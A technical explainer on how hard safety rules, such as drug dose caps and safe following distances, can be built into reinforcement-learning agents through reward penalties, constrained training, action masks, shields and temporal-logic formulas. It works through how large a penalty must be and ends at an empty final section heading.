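# Encoding experts' safety rules in reinforcement learning: reward penalties, constrained training, action masks and shields

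## What a hard constraint is and four ways to give it to a learning agent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, usually called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, observes what follows and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well things are going. Over many attempts, it shifts towards behaviour that brings in more reward. Researchers have used the method to play games, control robots and cars, and recommend drug doses for hospital patients. Experts have rules, especially for cars and hospitals, that the agent must not break whatever it might gain by doing so, such as a maximum dose or a minimum distance to the car ahead. Such a rule is a hard constraint. Hard constraints are awkward to express through a reward because a reward adds gains and losses into one total, while no gain is supposed to make up for breaking a hard constraint. Engineers have several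 ways to deal with this problem, which differ considerably in their requirements and results.

### The vocabulary, on a dosing example

Take an agent that sets a patient's dose of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, once every four hours for three days. That makes 18 decisions. (Nurses adjust the drug far more often than this, but the long step keeps the arithmetic small.)

The *state* is the information the agent has when it decides: the patient's blood pressure, recent laboratory results and current dose. The *action* is the new dose, which the agent picks from 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and training changes this rule. Suppose the reward is 1 for every four-hour window in which blood pressure stays in the target range, and 0 otherwise. One patient's three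 days form an *episode*.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted. Discounting multiplies each reward by a factor γ, a little below 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, three windows that earn 1, 0 and 1 give a return of 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.81, and three perfect days give about 8.5 rather than 18. Discounting also shrinks harms, so at the first decision, a harm in the last window of those three days counts about a sixth as much as the same harm in the first.

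The *value* of an action in a given state is the average return the agent would get by taking that action now and following its policy afterwards. It is an average because two patients with the same readings can respond differently to the same dose. A fully trained agent takes the action with the highest value. The states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving from one state to the next together make up a Markov decision process, or MDP.

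### What an expert means by "never"

Hospitals already use machines that enforce dosing rules on people. A smart infusion pump holds a library of drugs with soft and hard dose limits. A soft limit triggers a warning that the nurse can dismiss, while a hard limit forces the nurse either to program a different dose or to leave the safety software. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) examined 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions and found that clinicians had overridden 92.9% of the soft-limit alerts. The researchers work for Baxter, which makes such pumps, though the result is not favorable to its product. Many of the overrides may have been good medicine, because soft limits are designed to let clinicians exceed them when they have a reason.

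Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units*, studied a hospital in Bogotá whose pumps had a hard limit for noradrenaline of 0.8 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Staff tried to enter doses from 0.9 to 280. The 280 was 350 times the limit and presumably a typing slip, while the 0.9 may well have been intended. The pumps blocked both, among 5,589 attempts blocked across all drugs in 2023. But 34% of the infusions in those units ran in a basic mode outside the drug library, where the pump does not identify the drug and so cannot enforce its limit.

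We can take the Bogotá figure as the expert's rule: never above 0.8. The rule is a hard constraint because no gain in task performance, here time in the target range, can justify breaking it. A *violation* is a decision or state that breaks the rule as formally written. For the dosing agent, that means any choice of 1.0.

Not every rule an expert states firmly has this form. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels of safety. If the rule is written as a quantity c that must not rise above zero (for the dosing agent, the dose minus 0.8), the strongest level requires c ≤ 0 at every step. The middle level requires c ≤ 0 with at least some stated probability p. The weakest only encourages compliance, and the review includes here both penalties for exceeding the limit and caps on the *expected total* cost of an episode.

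The cap is at the bottom because it limits only the expected number of violations. A budget of 0.1 forbidden doses per patient allows an average of ten violations per hundred patients, and it does not distinguish between ten patients who receive one forbidden dose each and one patient who receives ten. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sets out seven ways to state a safety constraint, from this kind of average to a threshold the agent must respect at every step with probability 1. It also shows that the chance of at least one violation is never larger than the expected number of violations. Leaving discounting aside, a budget of 0.1 therefore still guarantees that at most 10% of patients receive a forbidden dose.

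A low probability of violation does not guarantee a low average number of violations. A policy that gives the forbidden dose to 5% of patients, at all 18 decisions, has a violation probability of 5% but averages 0.9 violations per patient. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a suitably chosen bound on expected cost can imply a probabilistic constraint, but the two are not equivalent. The exception is a budget of zero. A count of violations cannot be negative, so if its average is zero, the probability of a violation is zero too. In theory, a budget of zero therefore rules out violations, but training may not find a policy that meets it.

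A safety probability also needs a stated time period. Brunke and colleagues state theirs for each time step, whereas the 2026 paper requires the agent to stay in the safe set over the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. If each of the 18 decisions is safe with probability 99%, and violations are independent, a patient gets through three days without a violation only about 83% of the time. An expert who agrees to "99% safe" should ask whether that applies to each step or to the whole run.

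How strict a rule an expert can demand depends partly on what the agent controls. The agent fully controls the dose, so it can always obey "never above 0.8". No dosing policy could guarantee "blood pressure never below 60", because the patient can start bleeding at any moment. Brunke and colleagues observe a similar split in robotics, where limits on commands are typically hard while limits on the resulting states may be soft.

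### The same rule, encoded four ways

The simplest encoding is a *reward penalty*, a fixed amount subtracted from the reward when the agent breaks the rule. The agent can still choose any dose, but it loses, say, one point each time it chooses 1.0. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) classifies this as a soft method. The main advantage of soft methods is that they don't need a model of the patient or the machine, because the agent learns about safety from experience. However, the agent may behave unsafely while it gains that experience, particularly early in training, and there is no formal guarantee that it will be safe afterwards.

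In a *constrained MDP* the developer counts violations separately from the reward, as a cost. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, write the problem as maximising the expected return J_R subject to J_C ≤ α, where J_C is the expected cost and α the budget. For the dosing agent, the cost is 1 for each forbidden dose, and α might be 0.1 per patient. Many training methods then bring back a penalty, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier that rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under. The expert now has to say how many violations she would tolerate, which is probably easier than saying how many hours of good blood pressure one violation is worth.

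An *action mask* removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. With the 1.0 dose masked, the agent picks among the four remaining doses. It never learns that 1.0 is bad because it never tries it, and nobody has to adjust the reward.

A *shield* checks the action after the agent has chosen it and replaces it if it is unsafe. If the agent selects a dose of 1.0, the shield sends a permitted dose to the pump instead. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish replacement, where the substitute may be unrelated to the agent's choice, from projection, which uses the nearest safe action, in this case 0.8. The name comes from formal verification, and Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) brought the idea to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. They use "shield" whether it acts before or after the agent chooses, so their "preemptive shield" is what other authors call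 a mask. They also point out that a shield placed after the agent has to stay on when training ends. If the agent receives the ordinary reward for the shield's substitute action, training does not discourage it from selecting 1.0. Penalizing unsafe choices helps, but does not guarantee that the final policy will avoid them.

With a dose cap, masking and shielding are almost trivial, since a list of permitted doses is enough. They get harder when an action that breaks no rule now makes a later violation unavoidable. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank whose level must stay below 100 litres. An open inflow valve lets in up to 2 litres a second, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening the valve at 94 litres can let in as much as 6 more litres before it can be closed, which brings the level to 100 if nobody draws water in the meantime.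 The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. It has to keep the tank out of every *irrecoverable state*, a state that breaks no rule yet but from which every course of action leads to a violation.

Finding such states requires a model of what can happen next. The model can be crude, as the tank example shows, but it must cover every behavior of the real system that could affect safety. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that without such a model, methods with hard guarantees do not apply and only weaker ones remain. A tank's behavior is easy to bound, but it is hard to see who could supply a model of blood pressure in a patient with septic shock that is safe to rely on and still leaves the agent some choice.

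| Encoding | What it needs to know | What it promises during training | What it promises in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward penalty | The rule alone, plus a number for the penalty | Nothing; the agent can try forbidden actions | Fewer violations if the penalty is large enough and training succeeds; no guarantee |
| Constrained MDP | A measurable cost and a budget | Usually nothing, especially early on | An average cost within budget, if training reached a policy that meets it and conditions stay the same |
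| Action mask | The allowed actions in each state | No forbidden action, if the list is right | The same, while the mask stays on |
| Shield | A model of what happens next, and a safe substitute action | No violation, if the model covers what really happens | The same, while the shield stays on |

The methods in these rows can be combined. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) places methods on a continuum from hard to soft. It reserves hard enforcement for cases where a single violation would be catastrophic, and considers soft methods suitable for simulation, preferences and recoverable violations. It recommends soft penalties while the agent trains and a hard filter once it is in use. Krasowski and colleagues found support for a similar combination in tests on a simulated pendulum and a quadrotor, where a safety check enforced the rule and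 penalizing the agent each time the check intervened improved training.

### When the penalty is all there is

Often, though, a developer has only the penalty, and the agent then breaks the rule whenever the expected gain exceeds the penalty. Suppose that for one patient a dose of 0.8 has a value of 6.0 and the forbidden dose of 1.0 has a value of 6.5, assuming the agent keeps to permitted doses afterwards. A penalty of 1 lowers the second value to 5.5, so the agent chooses 0.8. In a sicker patient the values are 3.0 and 4.8. The same penalty lowers the second value only to 3.8, so the agent gives the forbidden dose. The agent is working as designed, but it breaks the rule for the patient who seems to benefit most, which is where a clinician would also be most tempted to break it and where the rule is most needed.

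A penalty weight that works for one robot may not work for another. Tessler and colleagues trained simulated robots to move while keeping average motor torque below 25%. A fixed penalty weight of 0.1 cut a hopping robot's torque from 31.5% to 15.7%, but left a humanoid's at 28.5%, almost the same as with no penalty. With a weight a thousand times larger, the humanoid's torque was still 30.5%, and its reward had dropped from 617 to 119. That last result looks more like a failure to learn than a penalty set too low, so a developer who sees violations cannot assume that raising the penalty will prevent them.

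Penalties can fail to deter people too. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports that when day-care centres introduced a fine for parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, and the number did not fall back when the fine ended. The parallel with a learning agent is only partial, because the fine may have replaced an obligation parents felt to the teachers. An untrained agent has no such obligation to lose, so a penalty should not backfire in that way. But a parent for whom being late is worth more than the fine will pay it, and an agent can likewise accept a penalty when breaking the rule earns more reward. A penalty can work as a prohibition only if it outweighs the gain from breaking the rule in every state the agent might reach, and if training brings the agent to act accordingly.

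## Writing the expert's rule as a condition a program can check

All four encodings assume that the rule is already written in a form a program can test. "Never above 0.8 micrograms" needs almost no work, because it involves one variable and one number. Most rules take longer, because the developer has to decide which variables the rule refers to, what the thresholds are, which actions it covers, over what period it applies and what the exceptions are.

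In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues translated German motorway law into formulas a program can check. They collected the statutes and court decisions, restated each rule in precise everyday language, defined its terms, and only then wrote a formula. A lawyer who can't read the formula can still check the restatement. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) separates putting a rule into logical form from deciding what each of its terms means in practice. An expert can often check the logic by reading it aloud, but defining the terms often requires numbers she has never had to state.

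### A maximum dose over 24 hours

The usual adult maximum for paracetamol is 4 grams in 24 hours. An agent that decides every four hours whether to give 0, 0.5 or 1 gram could apply this limit to each calendar day or to any 24-hour period. If the limit applies to each calendar day, a patient can have 1 gram at each of the last four decisions on Monday and the first four on Tuesday, which puts 6 grams into a single 24-hour period. If it applies to any 24-hour period, the program must check at each decision that the new dose plus the doses given at the previous five decisions do not exceed 4 grams. Whoever writes the check needs to ask the pharmacist which she means, though she would presumably say at once that she means any 24 hours.

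Suppose two patients have the same temperature, pain score and last dose, but one has had 4 grams over the previous five decisions and the other has had 2. Another gram would break the rule only for the first patient. If the state holds only current readings and the last dose, the agent cannot tell these patients apart and must treat them alike. It can then obey the rule only by being cautious with everyone, for example by never giving more than 0.5 grams at a time. A moderate penalty does not solve this. If one in four patients who share this state is at the limit, and the penalty is 10, the agent learns an expected penalty of 2.5 for a further gram and applies it to all four. A penalty large enough to stop the extra gram for the patient at the limit would also stop it for the other three.

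Adding the running total of the previous five doses to the state solves this. The agent still can't predict when it will next be able to give a full dose, because that depends on the size of the next dose to drop out of the window. To plan ahead, it needs all five doses in the state, which makes 3⁵ = 243 possible histories for each set of readings. That number is manageable, but a rule that covers more doses may produce too many.

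*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) turns the rule into a small automaton that runs alongside the agent. Instead of storing the whole history, the automaton records only what the rule depends on, such as which stage the agent has reached and how long ago. In five simulated control tasks, the agent had to visit two regions in order, stay out of danger zones and return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit. Agents with the automaton came close to full compliance. The comparison agents either received up to 500 past observations, enough to cover a whole episode, or had a network with its own memory. They did much worse on the full task than on a version without the 30-step deadline. They also trained on a different reward, so memory may not explain the whole gap.

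### A safe distance, with an exception for cut-ins

German traffic law requires drivers, "generally", to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to be able to stop if it brakes suddenly. Maierhofer and colleagues wrote this in temporal logic, a notation for "always", "until" and "within t seconds". With the names shortened, their formula is:

G( same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s](cut_in_starts) ⇒ safe_distance )

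G means "at every moment" and O[0, 3 s] means "at some moment in the last three seconds", while ∧, ¬ and ⇒ stand for "and", "not" and "if … then". So at every moment, if another car is ahead in the same lane and did not begin cutting in during the last three seconds, the gap must be safe. The "if" part excludes recent cut-ins because otherwise any driver could put the car in violation by pulling in front of it.

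"Safe" still needs a number. The required gap is

d = v²/(2b) − v_lead²/(2b_lead) + v·t,

where v and v_lead are the speeds of the two cars, b and b_lead are how hard they can brake, and t is the following car's reaction time. Maierhofer and colleagues assume braking of 10 m/s² for the following car and 10.5 for the one ahead, and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. With both cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the gap is 45 − 42.9 + 9, or about 11 metres. If the following car can brake at only 8 m/s², it doubles to 22 metres. If the reaction time is a full second instead, it is 32. An expert who approves the formula has therefore approved very little until she has seen these values.

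An if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so a car alone on the road obeys this rule. A compliance rate is therefore informative only if it is computed over *at-risk states*, where the rule applies and the next action could break it. The recorded vehicles that Maierhofer and colleagues tested scored 100% on the rule about forming an emergency lane in congestion, but the recordings contained no situation that required one.

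The formula leaves out the word "generally". A paper in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) accounts for the word by writing the rule twice, once to identify cases that certainly comply and once to identify cases that certainly violate it. A partial draft of the violation version applies only above 10 m/s and only if neither vehicle belongs to a convoy. Some cases match neither version and stay undecided. The compliance version is probably better for training, while someone counting offences would want the violation version.

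Such a formula can be used with different kinds of systems. *SanDRA* (2025) rewrites the same distance rule in another temporal logic to check a language model's driving decisions, because a rule placed in the model's prompt can be ambiguous.

### Turning the formula into a number

A true-or-false verdict gives a learning agent little information, because a gap that is one metre too short and a gap that is ten metres too short both fail. A *robustness score* also measures how far the behaviour is from the limit. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) defines it so that a positive score means the behaviour satisfies the rule, and the size shows by how much the behaviour satisfies or violates it. For a single condition, the score can be the margin, which here is the actual gap minus the required one. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in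 *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, set out the standard way to combine scores. "And" takes the smallest score among its parts, "always" takes the smallest over time, "eventually" takes the largest over time, and "not" flips the sign. If the margin at four successive moments is 12, 7, −2 and 5 metres, "always keep a safe distance" scores −2.

The score now distinguishes a near miss from a comfortable pass and shows whether a failed attempt improved on the last one. But because it is a minimum, it depends only on the worst value. Five requirements that each score 1 give the same result as one that scores 1 and four that score 10, so an agent that improves on four of them gets no higher score. Varnai and Dimarogonas call this the shadowing problem. It also occurs over time. Being two metres too close for a second scores the same as being that close for ten minutes.

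A formula may also mix metres, seconds and conditions with no natural unit, such as "in the same lane", and taking a minimum over these makes sense only if they share a common scale. Lin, Li and Althoff (2022), in *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates*, examined an earlier hand-made score for "in the same lane". It used the cars' positions but ignored their relative speed, and its scaling constant had to cover rare extremes, which left most real values close to zero. Their replacement simulates 1,000 possible paths for the car over the next 1.5 seconds and measures how often the condition keeps its current truth value. On 100 recorded highway scenes, 54% of the paths planned with hand-made scores scored better than the human driver's, compared with 88% for the new scores. Each percentage was measured with its own type of score, so the two are not strictly comparable.

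For a hard constraint, I think averaging is the worst of these distortions.

Suppose one policy keeps a metre to spare on every trip, while another is a metre short on half its trips and has five metres to spare on the rest. Their average scores are 1 and 2, so a reward based on the score favours the policy that breaks the rule on half its trips. For this reason, Bozkurt and colleagues maximise the probability of satisfying the rule instead of the average robustness. Capping the score at zero, so that spare margin earns nothing, also prevents large margins on some trips from making up for violations on others. However, the agent can still trade safety against other rewards. Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, used robustness as a reward with a weight of 10, next to a reward for progress with a weight of 8. Used this way,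 a low robustness score is still a penalty that other rewards can outweigh, although it is more finely graded than a fixed penalty.

### The expert names the crash, not the speed

The rule "never hit a pedestrian" is broken only when the crash happens, but the car may lose its last chance to avoid the crash some time earlier. Ignoring steering and reaction time, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h. If a pedestrian is 10 metres ahead, the car hasn't broken the rule yet, but it is in an irrecoverable state because it will hit the pedestrian even if it brakes immediately. To stop within 10 metres, it had to be travelling below about 45 km/h.

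Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, expect the engineer to list the unsafe states but not the irrecoverable ones. They assume only that an agent in an irrecoverable state will commit a violation within some fixed number of steps. An agent with an accurate model can then avoid violations by looking at least that many steps ahead. The car would need to look ahead at least as long as it takes to stop.

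Huang and colleagues point out that a planner with a two-second horizon cannot properly handle a violation 2.1 seconds away. In their example, a car overtakes a long truck while approaching a no-overtaking sign. The car complies with the rule until it reaches the sign, but by then it has no room to move back to the right. After training, their agent's estimated value began to fall about 70 metres before the sign, whereas a direct check of the rule reacted at 50 metres.

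The safe-distance rule already deals with this problem, because its braking formula gives the smallest gap from which the car can still stop. The rule "blood pressure never below 60" does not, and no simple equation gives the last moment at which a drug would still prevent the fall. A developer can ask the clinician which earlier signs would make her act and write a second rule based on them, but there is no proof that acting on those signs will always prevent the fall. Where a good model exists, a reachability check can compute the states from which a violation can still be avoided.

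### When two rules cannot both hold

The paracetamol limit has no irrecoverable states, because the agent can always give nothing. But suppose the clinician adds a rule that severe pain must never go untreated, and paracetamol is the only drug the agent controls. For a patient in severe pain who has already had 4 grams, every action breaks a rule.

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe how the self-driving car company nuTonomy handled such conflicts. In a *rulebook*, each rule gives every possible outcome a violation score, with zero for full compliance, and the rules are ranked by priority. If the ranking is complete, the better of two outcomes is the one with the lower score on the highest-ranked rule where their scores differ. For example, when avoiding collisions ranks above not crossing a double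 line, a car that cannot stop before an obstacle will cross the line to avoid it, and no number of line crossings counts as worse than a collision. The ranking can also be partial, so developers can settle the remaining priorities later.

Rulebooks contain no unbreakable rules, so how badly the car breaks a rule matters a lot. If exceeding the speed limit scores 1 and obeying it scores 0, a car that has exceeded the limit once can't improve its score by slowing down. If the score is the time spent above the limit, slowing down sooner keeps it lower.

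One drawback of strict ranking is that any improvement on the top rule, however small, outweighs any amount of harm under the rules below it. If the top rule measures impact energy, a reduction of one joule justifies breaking every other rule. Developers could round the scores into coarse bands, but someone would then have to choose where each band begins and ends.

The order of the rules can also determine which vehicle the car hits. Censi and colleagues had their planner drive at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles appeared about 12 metres away, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane, too close for it to stop. With a single rule against collisions, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit more slowly. When avoiding collisions that were its own fault took priority over avoiding those that others caused, it stayed in its lane and hit at a higher speed.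 The researchers argue that engineers should leave such choices to regulation, after public debate. Their cars used about 15 rules at the time, and they estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200.

Building a ranking of rules into a reward is harder than writing the ranking down. Huang and colleagues rank the safe distance above the no-overtaking sign, and both above the rule against driving faster than traffic to the left. However, they trained on each rule separately and suggest combining the results with weights. Weights preserve a ranking only if each rule's weight is large enough to outweigh all the lower-ranked rules combined.

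### What gets lost, and how to notice it

Any encoding the developer chooses can enforce only the written test. The expert may approve a formula without seeing all its consequences, so the best way to find where the test differs from what she meant is to ask her about specific cases.

Developers can find missing exceptions by looking at cases where competent people appear to break the rule. Of the more than 2,500 recorded vehicles that Maierhofer and colleagues checked, only 63% kept the safe distance, and 37% obeyed all the rules tested. Some of these drivers were surely too close. Others may have been flagged because the formula lacked an exception. It excuses a short distance only when another vehicle cuts in, but a driver pulling out to overtake also gets closer to the slower car while still overlapping its lane. The expert can review a sample of the flagged moments and judge which were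 real violations. Developers also leave out exceptions on purpose. Huang and colleagues omitted two of the three exceptions to the rule about faster driving on the right because their data had no broad lane markings or ramps. That was reasonable for their data, but the shortened rule would be wrong on a road with ramps.

Context can be missing from the data as well as from the rule. For example, if a patient took paracetamol at home, the running total starts too low. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found that driving rewards often use a fixed target speed, typically based on the speed limit, and ignore traffic and weather. A simple test for missing context is to give the expert only the variables the agent receives and ask her to decide. Anything else she asks for may belong in the state.

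Writing a rule as a condition usually leaves out the reason for it. The 4-gram limit protects the liver, so it may be too high for a patient with liver disease, but the inequality doesn't account for that. The simplest collision penalties have the same defect. Abouelazm and colleagues note that these penalties treat a minor bump at low speed like hitting a pedestrian at high speed. To find such gaps, the developer can ask the expert for one case that passes the test but is still alarming, and one that fails the test but isn't.

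Experts usually state rules one at a time, so they seldom say how the rules rank against each other. An engineer can find the ranking by showing them two outcomes at a time, each breaking a different rule, and asking which is worse. If the answers are circular, with A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, at least one rule probably needs to be split into severe and minor violations.

Finally, a formula treats its thresholds and measurements as exact. A one-metre error matters a lot when the required gap is 11 metres. The developer can shift each threshold by its plausible error, count how many results change, and show the expert those cases. If she would worry about a true gap of 10.5 metres, the program should require a measured gap of at least 12.

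## How large a penalty must be, and when no size works

A penalty of 1 per forbidden dose kept the dosing agent within the rule for one patient but not for a sicker one. For this rule, though, a penalty that works for every patient is easy to find. Three perfect days have a return of about 8.5, so a forbidden dose can never gain more than that. With a penalty of 9, a permitted dose is always better, and a fully trained agent never gives a forbidden one. Nine is an *exact penalty*, a finite penalty large enough that every best policy under the penalised reward also obeys the rule.

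The calculation is short because the agent is penalized as soon as it breaks the rule and can always choose a permitted dose instead. The penalty for a collision is harder to calculate, because the agent may make its mistake several seconds before the crash, and whether the mistake leads to a crash may depend on chance.

### When the harm comes later

Thomas and colleagues worked out how large the penalty must be when the harm is delayed. They assume that the system is deterministic, meaning that each action in each state has only one possible result. As before, an irrecoverable state must lead to a violation within a fixed number of steps, H. They model a violation as putting the agent in a permanent failure state, where it loses C at every step.

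Their proof compares the best that can follow an unsafe action with the worst that can follow a safe one. After the unsafe action, the agent collects at most the maximum reward r_max for H steps and then loses C per step for ever, so its return is at most

[r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H] / (1 − γ).

After the safe action, the agent can stay safe for good. Even if it earns only the minimum reward r_min at every step, its return is r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is certain to have the higher value if this second amount exceeds the first. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and solving for C gives

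C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the thresholds are:

| Longest delay before the violation (H steps) | Loss per step (C) | The same penalty charged once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.106 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,100 |

The last column is C divided by 1 − γ, the total of an endless loss of C per step, discounted to the moment of the violation. A developer who ends the episode at a collision and subtracts a single amount needs this column, because the middle one would make the penalty 100 times too small.

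The minimum penalty rises steeply because discounting reduces the penalty's weight at the time of the decision that caused the harm. An agent that crashes after 500 steps can collect up to 99.3 of the 100 points available to an agent that never crashes, while the penalty is discounted to 0.66% of its size.

H counts decisions rather than seconds, so the penalty needed depends on how often the car makes decisions. A car braking at 8 m/s² needs about 1.7 seconds to stop from 50 km/h, so a car that can no longer avoid a pedestrian will hit them within that time. At ten decisions a second, H is 18 and a single penalty of about 20 is enough. At a hundred decisions a second, H is 174, and the threshold rises to about 475 unless the developer also raises γ to match the shorter steps.

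The formula can give a larger penalty than necessary because it is based on the worst case, in which a safe agent earns the minimum reward forever. If the reward is at least 0.5 at every step, the threshold for H = 10 is negative, and no penalty is needed because crashing already loses the agent so much future reward. Simulated walking robots often receive a constant "alive bonus" that has this effect. Thomas and colleagues removed it from their tests so that the task reward would not implicitly include the safety rule.

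Their result describes the best policy under the true dynamics, which the agent has to estimate. To allow for errors, they have the model predict a set of possible next states and the agent judge each action by the worst of them. The agent then still chooses safely, provided that the set always contains the true next state and at least one action looks good enough under this test. In their experiments, however, they gave up this guarantee and averaged over the model's predictions. This was probably sensible, because averaging worked better. They suspected that judging by the worst case was too conservative and harmed exploration.

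### A threshold exists, but the reward moves it

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved a related result for an agent that is penalised once, when it fails. The system must again be deterministic, the rewards must be bounded, and there must be a limit on how long an agent can put off a failure it can no longer avoid. Under these conditions, there is a finite penalty above which every best policy for the penalised reward avoids failure from any state where that is possible, and no safe policy earns more reward. Raising the penalty further changes nothing in theory, because the agent never incurs it.

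Even in ordinary models, there may be no limit on the delay. A balancing robot with a weak motor has a tipping angle beyond which it can't pull itself upright. In a smooth mathematical model, a robot that starts just beyond that angle can take any length of time to fall, so no single H covers every case. Massiani and colleagues suggest that such models are usually wrong about these very slow failures, and that a developer can base the limit on how the real machine behaves.

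Their simulated satellite shows how much the threshold depends on the task reward. The satellite fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. The discount factor is 0.6, so even a reward of 1 at every step would add up to only 2.5. When the satellite earned 1 for resting at its target height and nothing elsewhere, any penalty above zero was enough. When it earned 1 for being near that height at any speed, the threshold rose to 111, because it could now collect reward while flying past too fast to recover. A third reward, which subtracted reward for high speed and thruster use, needed a penalty of 136. All three rewards are reasonable ways to describe the same task, so a developer who switches between them after setting the penalty may not notice that it is now far too small.

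As in the earlier formula, delay raises the threshold that the penalty must exceed. In another of their examples, a robot loses a point a second while it drives along a shelf to safety, five seconds away, and gains a point a second while it falls off the near end. With a discount that cuts the weight of a reward by 63% for each second of delay, the threshold is 4.4 if the fall lasts one second and 39 if it lasts three. The researchers therefore advise penalising the earliest detectable sign of an unavoidable failure, which for this robot means when it leaves the shelf rather than when it hits the ground.

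Many agents are also trained to be somewhat random, and no finite penalty rules out forbidden actions completely for them. Soft actor-critic, a widely used training method, adds a bonus for unpredictable action choices, weighted by a number called the temperature. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) point out in *Viability of Future Actions* that the best policy under such a bonus gives every action some probability, including the forbidden ones. With two actions and a temperature of 0.2, the penalty must make the forbidden action's value 2.8 points lower than the other's to reduce it to one choice in a million. At a temperature of 1, the difference must be 13.8 points. If the penalty is above a finite threshold, though, the *most likely* action is safe in every state that is still safe, so a developer can train with randomness and then always use the most likely action. Thomas and colleagues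 built their algorithm on soft actor-critic, so their threshold does not strictly apply to the random policy it trains.

### When chance decides

In the deterministic case, an unsafe action leads to harm with certainty. Suppose instead that breaking the rule gains b and causes harm with probability e, and that the agent pays a penalty P only if the harm occurs. The expected penalty is eP, so breaking the rule is the worse choice only if

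P > b/e.

For a gain of 1, the penalty must exceed 10 if the harm happens one time in ten, and 100,000 if it happens one time in 100,000. With a penalty of 1,000 and a gain of 1, the agent breaks the rule whenever the risk is below one in a thousand. That threshold is the *indifference point*, the probability of harm at which a risky course and a safe one have equal expected reward.

For rare harms, even a penalty above the threshold may have no effect, because the agent has to experience the harm before it can learn from it. If each violation has a one in 100,000 chance of causing the harm, an agent that breaks the rule 10,000 times in training has a 90% chance of never encountering it. In that case, the agent learns that breaking the rule has no bad consequences, however large the penalty is.

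The best remedy is to penalize the risky act itself. If driving too close gains the agent 0.5 points and leads to a crash one time in 100,000, a penalty on crashes must exceed 50,000 points, while a penalty on driving too close need only exceed 0.5. The agent also receives the second penalty every time it drives too close, so it learns quickly. This is another good reason to ask the expert for a rule about distance as well as one about crashes.

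Missing information has the same effect as chance. For the paracetamol patients who looked alike to the agent, e was a quarter, so the penalty had to be more than four times the gain.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, give a general threshold for systems with chance. They consider tasks that always end, without discounting, in either a safe or an unsafe final state, and they call a policy safe if it makes the probability of an unsafe ending as small as possible. Their *Minmax penalty* is

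(r_max − r_min) × D/K.

D, the diameter, is the largest expected number of steps to the end of the task, from any starting state and under any policy that eventually finishes. K, the controllability, measures how much the agent's choices affect safety. Each pair of policies has a state where their chances of a safe ending differ most, and K is the smallest of these differences over all pairs. The formula is in effect b/e again, because the most that one policy can gain over another is the range of rewards times D, and the least by which their risks can differ is K. With rewards from 0 to 1 and a diameter of 100 steps, the penalty is 100 if K is 1 and 10,000 if K is 0.01. If K is 0, the agent's choices make no difference to safety and the formula is undefined.

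*ROSARL* also states that any smaller penalty makes the best policy unsafe, but this can't be true in general. For example, no penalty is needed when the safe route is also the most rewarding. The threshold is better read as a penalty that is always large enough.

Nobody can compute D and K for a realistic task, because both require comparing every policy. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore let the agent set its own penalty during training, equal to the gap between the highest and lowest values it has estimated so far. This treats K as 1, so the first penalties are too small in an uncertain environment, but each accident lowers the agent's estimates and so raises the next penalty. In a small grid world where the agent started beside lava and sometimes slipped in a random direction, more slipping led to larger penalties and longer, more careful routes, but also to more deaths, because no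 penalty can stop the agent from slipping.

Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random outcomes, but it fails as stated. They call an action unsafe if it carries at least some risk p of eventual harm, however well the agent acts afterwards, and assume that an unsafe action leads to harm within H steps with probability at least q. Their bound works only if qγ^H is greater than p, which is impossible because, by their own definitions, q is never greater than p. The extension fails because actions with risks just above and just below p are almost equally dangerous, so no fixed penalty can reliably separate them. The bound does work if there is a clear gap between the risks of safe and unsafe actions. If safe actions carry a risk of at most 1%, while unsafe ones cause harm within ten steps at least 20% of the time, the penalty C must exceed about 4.8, compared with 0.106 when outcomes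 are certain.

### Risks that no action removes

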